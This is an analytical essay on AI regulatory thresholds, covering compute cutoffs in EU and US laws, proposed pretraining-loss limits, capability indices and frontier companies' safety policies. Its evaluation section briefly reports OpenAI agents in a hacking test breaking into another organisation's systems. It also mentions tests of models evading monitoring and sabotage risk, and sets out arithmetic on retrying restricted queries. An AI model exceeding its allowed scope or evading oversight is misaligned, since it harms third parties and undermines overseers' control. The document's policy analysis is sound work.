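Few models will fall in the doubtful range of 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. The range is less than one doubling wide, and the training compute of leading models was doubling roughly every six months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation. A provider that forgot to count its synthetic data could make a larger error than one that measured everything slightly carelessly.

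As a rough criterion, the guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 FLOP cutoff for a systemic-risk model. If the company is modifying a systemic-risk model and can't find out its training compute, it uses a third of that cutoff instead.

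A compute threshold for modifications spares thousands of small firms that adapt models for their own purposes. But the amount of computation used in a modification is a poor guide to how much it changes the risk, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it.

### What each law does with the number

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to the systemic-risk class. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the cutoff or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. With its notification, the provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this.

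The Commission can correct a false pass by designating a model below the cutoff, using criteria such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. These criteria include another cutoff, since the Act presumes a model has a large market reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly applicable AI model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

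Under SB 53, all frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The training-compute threshold alone determines which models are covered, since the law creates no presumption that a developer could rebut and gives officials no power to designate a model below the threshold.

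New York's RAISE Act originally combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in compute costs. It had a separate test for models made by distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version uses 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue test, and is due to take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind.

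The federal government first set a training-compute threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The cutoff was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because a much smaller model might help somebody design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

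| Measure | Cutoff | Legal effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption, leading to extra duties | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Trigger | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | 10^26, plus $500 million revenue | Trigger | Due in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Trigger for reporting | Revoked |

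The federal government's current approach has no public numerical threshold. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework.

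Officials who choose models case by case can consider abilities that a compute figure doesn't reflect. But if they keep their criteria secret, a developer can't tell in advance whether its next model qualifies, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. Kaplow argued for standards on the assumption that an adjudicator would at least explain the decision afterwards.

### Why legislators chose compute

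The strongest practical argument for a compute threshold is that a developer plans a large training run months ahead, so it can learn early that a duty will apply and arrange security and safety tests.

Compute is also easy to calculate from records that a company already keeps, so disputes over it are mostly about bookkeeping. Testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack may take specialists weeks, and two teams may disagree about the result.

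*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives further reasons for regulating through compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, and a company that rents its chips leaves billing records with the cloud provider. But neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figure. Some of Nvidia's chips have counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and someone could reach them through the chip's firmware.

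Estimates made without the company's records can be far off. Anthropic's recent statement about its training compute surprised many outside observers. After the statement, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of this kind, cut his estimate for one series of Claude models severalfold from about 3 × 10^26 operations (reply in *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). A regulator who relies on such estimates could face errors much larger than 30%.

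Training compute distinguishes very large models from very small ones. A model trained with 10^20 operations will not discover new flaws in software, so regulators can safely leave it alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using training compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Compute is better suited to this more modest task than to identifying which models are dangerous.

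### How the proxy goes wrong

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and under 3 × 10^24 the year after. The computation needed for the same ability would fall from the Californian cutoff to the European one in about 15 months. Two months of such progress would raise efficiency by about 35%, which is more than the 30% measurement error that the Commission allows.

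The rate is an average inferred from benchmark scores and may be much higher for some abilities than others. But even a threefold annual gain would cut the computation needed by a factor of 27 in three years, and legislators in 2025 copied a threshold from a 2023 order.

Reinforcement learning has also changed how training compute relates to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining once accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and that more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now use more compute in later stages, including reinforcement learning. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines count those stages toward the total, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ considerably in ability.

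A compute count for a distilled model may omit part of the relevant computation. Suppose a large model with 400 billion parameters writes two trillion tokens of training text, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 operations at two operations per parameter per token. A new model with 30 billion parameters then trains on ten trillion tokens, including these, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total of 3.4 × 10^24 is about a third of the European cutoff. A developer that counts only this total leaves out the large model's own training, which the small model has benefited from and which may have taken ten times as much computation.

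Every threshold in the table excludes computation at the time of use. A model that can reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, performs better without any further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration and not an experimental result, that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one go might need only 10^24 in a model that compensates with extra computation when it runs. The user has to pay for that computation every time, which limits how widely people can use such an ability, though a well-funded attacker may need it only once.

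A developer may also plan its training deliberately to stay below a cutoff.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

A fixed cutoff also covers more models every year, because chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. For a cutoff that instead covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year.

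Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from these trends. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European cutoff to 10^26. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use 10^25 for large developers, down from the 10^26 it supported for SB 53, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

A compute cutoff could rightly rise or fall over time, depending on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its cutoff should rise as those models improve, to keep identifying the leaders. SB 53 addresses catastrophes, such as an AI model helping to kill more than 50 people. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when better models appear. As improved algorithms make that ability possible with less compute, a law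 against the danger needs a lower cutoff. The law will then cover more and more companies, and its duties will become harder to justify for the many models that turn out to be harmless.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said on November 30 that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. He said the cutoff was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. A revenue test like California's would address much of the concern about smaller developers. Anthropic's figures, which came out four days later, weaken his comparison because some leading models turned out to have used less than a tenth of the compute he assumed.

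Bommasani and colleagues advised California to allow for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. SB 53 partly does this by requiring the state's technology department to review the definitions every year, starting in January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### Claude models below the Californian cutoff

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to backslashN, a colleague of Kaplan's clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is close to the total that SB 53 counts.

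More than half of the year's Claude models are therefore not frontier models under California's SB 53, although the law was written with companies like Anthropic in mind. Anthropic has no duty under the law to publish a transparency report when it releases one of these models, and its legally required safety framework need not cover them. If one escaped Anthropic's control, the provision for reporting incidents with frontier models would not apply.

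Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. It needs to have started training only one model above 10^26, and Kaplan said "most", not all, so several could be above it. Nesov guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, are among them. The company's revenue is far above $500 million. It publishes safety reports with its releases anyway, so the public may not notice any difference as long as it continues.

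A company whose models all stay below the cutoff is not a frontier developer, because SB 53 uses the same figure to define both models and developers. The revenue test therefore does not apply to it. A company with $50 billion in revenue and the most capable model in the world, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, would have no obligations under this law, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue and a mediocre model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report.

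A small amount of extra training can also change a model's status. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, then releases the model with a total of 9 × 10^25. Six months later it releases an update trained with another 2 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The update is a frontier model and the original is not, even if users can hardly tell them apart.

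The cutoff in effect restricts the most efficient developers least. IT之家 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that a cutoff of 10^25 might affect his company more than most others because Anthropic trains more efficiently. He could not be sure, since developers generally keep their training compute secret. California can't easily find out how many other advanced models fall below 10^26 either, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report models it doesn't cover. McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models, outside regulation.

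The same models probably exceed the EU's cutoff of 10^25 floating-point operations. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU, but it would not trigger any duties under SB 53 in California, where Anthropic built it.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Two weeks before Kaplan's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed measuring something closer to ability. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a text of N tokens is

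loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures loss on its internal source code, which the models have not seen, and that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7.

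*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) includes a long passage from the proposal. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is close to 2, but he doesn't know which abilities. He suggests that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Unlike the compute thresholds in the table, these limits would hold developers back until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

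A limit on loss has a clear advantage over a limit on compute, because a more efficient algorithm doesn't move a model across it. If a developer finds an algorithm that predicts equally well with a tenth of the arithmetic, the model's compute falls but its loss stays the same. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

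Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their losses hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, so that the sum in the formula is 700 for both. If one company's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its model's loss is 0.70. If the other's splits it into 1,250, its model's loss is 0.56, which appears to be far past the limit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than they are. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also have to use the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily.

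A developer could also make a model's loss look worse than its capabilities warrant. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to every token containing that letter, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but catching subtler versions would require somebody competent to inspect the training data and algorithms.

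More basically, loss measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025. The curve is also uncertain because, as OpenAI acknowledges, there is little unseen test data.

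Kaplan's own figures show the same gap. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* lists Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with nearly identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic compiles from many capability tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) singles out OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored only 137. Anthropic didn't test all the models under the same conditions, which could explain a difference of two or three points but probably not one of 22.

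Loss can also change without a matching change in ability. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Gains in measured capability have not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

Kaplan concludes that a limit on loss alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting period to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry because unused improvements would accumulate and could cause a sudden jump if the limit were lifted or somebody stole the improvements. They still favour the proposal because a delay would be useful even if developers later made up some of the lost time, and because a limited agreement could lead to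 a broader one.

### Measuring capability directly

An index such as Anthropic's avoids the need for a proxy as distant as compute or loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes how to build one from tests of very different difficulty. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The researchers choose the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

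Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no such scale measures how much better one model is than another. Degrees on a thermometer are all the same size, but a step from 130 to 140 on a capability index may be much larger or smaller than one from 140 to 150. This matters less for a cutoff than for a claim about the speed of progress, because a verdict requires only that models be in the right order. It does matter for a guard band, since a margin of five points could be large at one part of the scale and trivial at another.

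The index may rank models in the wrong order for a regulator's purpose. A model that excels at mathematics but knows little about viruses could rank above a model with the opposite profile, while a regulator worried about pandemics would want the second ranked higher. A legal threshold of 150 would also depend on whoever maintains the index, because adding or dropping benchmarks can change the scores.

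Kaplan's proposal uses several measures instead of one number. As Radar Digital summarises it, developers would evaluate what their finished models can do, how well the models can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models AI already does. Independent evaluators with access to the developers' internal processes would take part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's first figures for some of these measures and reports how it divides its computing power among different uses.

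These measures track danger more closely than an operation count does, and they are harder to get around through reinforcement learning or distillation. But they lack most of what made compute attractive to legislators, because the tests are expensive and the results come late and are open to dispute. A law could keep a low compute cutoff to determine which developers must run the tests, then base their duties on the results. If California did this, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would at least be tested.

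## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies have already written safety policies that base their precautions on tests of what a model can do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, following a design by METR. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies and their shared elements, starting with capability thresholds, which describe levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

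Companies usually describe a capability threshold in words rather than as a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An anti-doping laboratory can compare a reading of 11.2 with a limit of 11.0, but no instrument measures "significant help", so the company has to turn the description into something it can test.

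### From a sentence to a verdict

Anthropic starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, by what route, and where a lack of skill or knowledge would normally stop them. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it also had to argue convincingly that it had not overlooked any route with a substantial risk. If it had overlooked one, the tests would measure the wrong abilities, and running more of them would not help.

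Researchers then write tests for the abilities that matter in the threat model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability threshold. The company then has two cutoffs, a written description of the capability it cares about and a score on a proxy test, and only expert judgment connects them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the tests, so outsiders can't check the connection.

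A model can score badly because it refuses to answer, or because the tester gave it poor instructions or no software tools. Elicitation is the attempt to remove such obstacles and find out the most the model can do. Anthropic tests versions without safety training and considers what a realistic attacker could add through further training or expert prompting. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

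Experts assess the test results in a written report, and designated people decide whether the model passes. At Anthropic, these are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, they had to share a decision to release a model with the board before going ahead. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. The AI company writes the threshold, designs and grades the tests, and earns money if its model passes. A medical device maker also proposes its own endpoint, but the FDA decides whether the device passes.

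A model that did not pass needed the safeguards that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These protect against persistent attempts to misuse the model and secure its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by most attackers.

### Placing the doubt on the developer

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it showed that a model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. If it couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed, even with no proof that it had. Tests that serve this purpose are called rule-out evaluations. The rule resembles the lower-limit rule for the diagnostic program, where the maker has to show that the product is good enough. Since more ability is worse here, the highest plausible value has to be below the line:

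measured ability + ability that elicitation missed + gains before the next test < threshold

Sampling error can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, but poor elicitation always makes it look safer. OpenAI therefore treats any single measurement as a lower bound on the capabilities people will eventually get out of the model.

A developer that needed safeguards only after somebody had proved its model dangerous would benefit from testing badly, much as a device maker under the upper-limit rule benefits from a tiny trial. Under a rule-out requirement, careless testing leaves the second term large, so the developer can't clear the model. The requirement works only if the people deciding are honest about how much the testers may have missed.

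Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer, or guard band, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer in favor of informal forecasts, because nobody could yet predict how large the buffer should be and because the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish it.

The simplest way to rule out an ability is to show that a model lacks an easier one it depends on. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy set another threshold at the point where a model could fully replace one of the company's entry-level remote researchers. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, since a model that fails at these could not do a researcher's whole job. A model that can do them may still be far from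 replacing a researcher, so the test is informative only while models fail it.

### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. Unlike with earlier models, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was over the weapons threshold, though it had not concluded that the model was.

Part of the evidence came from a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Anthropic described the trial in the system card, the safety document published with the release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, and outside graders scored the plans.

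| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.5 |

Anthropic's rough risk model treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as adding minimal risk and a ratio of 5 or more as adding significant risk. A ratio of 5 was impossible, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, below the lower cutoff, so the point-estimate rule would have passed it.

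The trial was much too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. If ±13 describes the spread among individual participants, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7. If it is a 95% margin on the group's average, the interval is 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8. The ratio is also very sensitive to the internet-only group's average. If those few people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9.

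Even on the more favourable reading, Anthropic's trial would have needed more than 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that a true ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8. Recruiting them would have been slow and expensive, and the trial would still have measured written plans, which are a proxy for the ability in the threshold. That ability includes producing and using a weapon.

Sonnet 4 stayed on the ordinary safeguards. The upper end of its interval is about 2.5 if the ±11 describes individual participants, and about 3.0 on the second reading. The trial alone clears the model only in the first case. Anthropic could also draw on other tests for both models.

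The formula for weighing mistakes makes the decision on Opus 4 easy to defend. Needless safeguards annoy some biologists and use some computing power, while missing a dangerous ability could contribute to mass deaths. If missing the ability is even 99 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, the company should add them once the probability of a dangerous ability exceeds 1%.

### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

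OpenAI has two levels in each of its three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" generally means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. "Critical" means that a model poses an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and judges whether a model has reached a capability level. The framework does not require OpenAI to treat a model as having reached a level whenever it cannot rule that out, but OpenAI has repeatedly taken on this burden of proof. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.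 It took the same precaution in cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

In August 2026, early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise new attacks from a general instruction. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further testing had shown the model did meet the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards described in its *Safety overview* (2026). If OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, development would have continued under weaker security for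 more than three weeks.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its rule about Critical models. The framework says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models after OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into another organisation's systems. The largest training run stayed on hold until August 28, but smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still planning the update in mid-August.

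If the new controls are treated as the missing standard, OpenAI wrote that standard while deciding whether Astra met it, which has the same weakness as choosing a clinical trial's endpoint after seeing some of the data. The precautions were still burdensome. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers, and it warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

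### When a model passes every test

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This score saturated the benchmark, which can't measure ability beyond its hardest question. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

A rule-out test gradually loses its value as models saturate it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model is over the threshold, and that a model over it would pass a test 99% of the time. If models below the threshold pass only 5% of the time, a failed test lowers the evaluators' estimate from 20% to about 0.3%. If models below the threshold pass 95% of the time a few generations later, a passed test raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%.

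In cybersecurity, OpenAI could replace the saturated benchmark with a demonstration. Experts gave Astra a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both, which was strong evidence that it had crossed the threshold. Showing that a model can't do something is harder, and this problem was most serious for AI research.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, reported that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for the entry-level-researcher threshold, so they no longer provided useful evidence that the model was below it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 respondents thought that three months of work on supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

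Those 16 were not a random sample of qualified judges, and they worked for the company whose model they were judging. Even in a random sample, zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of qualified judges disagreeing. However, people who use a model for research every day may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses.

Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The two statements are hard to reconcile under version 2.2 of the policy, which was still in force and required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A judgment that the model hasn't crossed the threshold is weaker than that.

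The practical difference was small, however. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When a verdict is this unreliable, it is sensible for a company to do what a fail would require, if it is able to.

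### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy included a promise to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

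Anthropic now says it can't follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. If a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic promises to delay development when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

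A Risk Report every three to six months replaces the pass-or-fail assessment of each model. In it, Anthropic must describe its models' abilities and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must still discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds, but the answer is one part of a larger judgment. If a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need, at least one external reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly.

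The new policy also narrows the threshold for basic weapons assistance, which no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". It drops the entry-level-researcher threshold, but every Risk Report now includes the case about misaligned goals that this threshold would have triggered, so the new policy is stricter in this respect.

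Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, records several later changes of wording. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons was the ability to significantly help a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Because the new wording requires more ability and less damage, a model could meet the old threshold but not the new one, or the reverse. Anthropic has also twice revised the threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic writes in the changelog that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

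### Whether the commitments loosened as they began to bind

Critics see a pattern in when Anthropic has loosened its safety policy. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer and reduced a threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint for further testing. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that models had reached the research threshold.

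Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of version 3.0, told *TIME* he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a new ability could trigger a stop in development. Without such triggers, the danger might grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic replies that nobody can specify the right tests far in advance. Its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical, and a fixed test might miss a new danger or be triggered long before a real one exists. The company's record with the two-to-eight-hour software tasks supports this, since they looked like a reasonable checkpoint in 2024 but soon became useless for ruling anything out. Anthropic also admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

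This reply explains why Anthropic replaced fixed tests with written arguments, but not why its promise to pause now depends on competitors, a change unrelated to measurement. Anthropic justifies that change by claiming that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe. This may be true, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, and it kept a commitment based on the opposite view until that commitment was about to become burdensome. Anthropic defends the narrower security standard by arguing that the few employees able to steal a model add little to the danger from many people misusing it. This is plausible, though it would have been more convincing a year earlier.

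### The current policies compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | High and Critical levels in three categories | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
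| Use of tests | Evidence for a Risk Report, with no fixed tests | Indicative thresholds, then judgment | Alert thresholds, then judgment |
| Main effect of crossing | ASL-3 or stronger for weapons; other plans vary by threshold | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) comes closest to the metrologists' method. The company sets an alert threshold that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. The gap between the two, which the company calls a safety buffer, is a guard band. When a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they decide it is still far away, the company may move the alert threshold. This may be reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but a company that could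 move it after every unfavorable result would rarely fail a model.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this version adds tracked levels, which bring in precautions earlier, and raises the security standard for misuse risks.

All three companies may consider what competitors do. Google DeepMind may accept more risk from a release if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on what other developers have released. Medical trials have a similar problem when each new device is slightly worse than the last and becomes the comparison for the next. OpenAI guards against such a decline by promising to stay more protective than the other developer and to announce when it lowers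 its requirements. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

The framework that xAI (2025) published in August 2025 promised quantitative thresholds, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two of them. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure.

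These cutoffs are easy to check but lenient. If each attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 59 phrasings would have a 95% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A model that lies in 49% of MASK's tests would also pass. Both cutoffs measure how a model behaves, not how much harm it could do if its safeguards failed.

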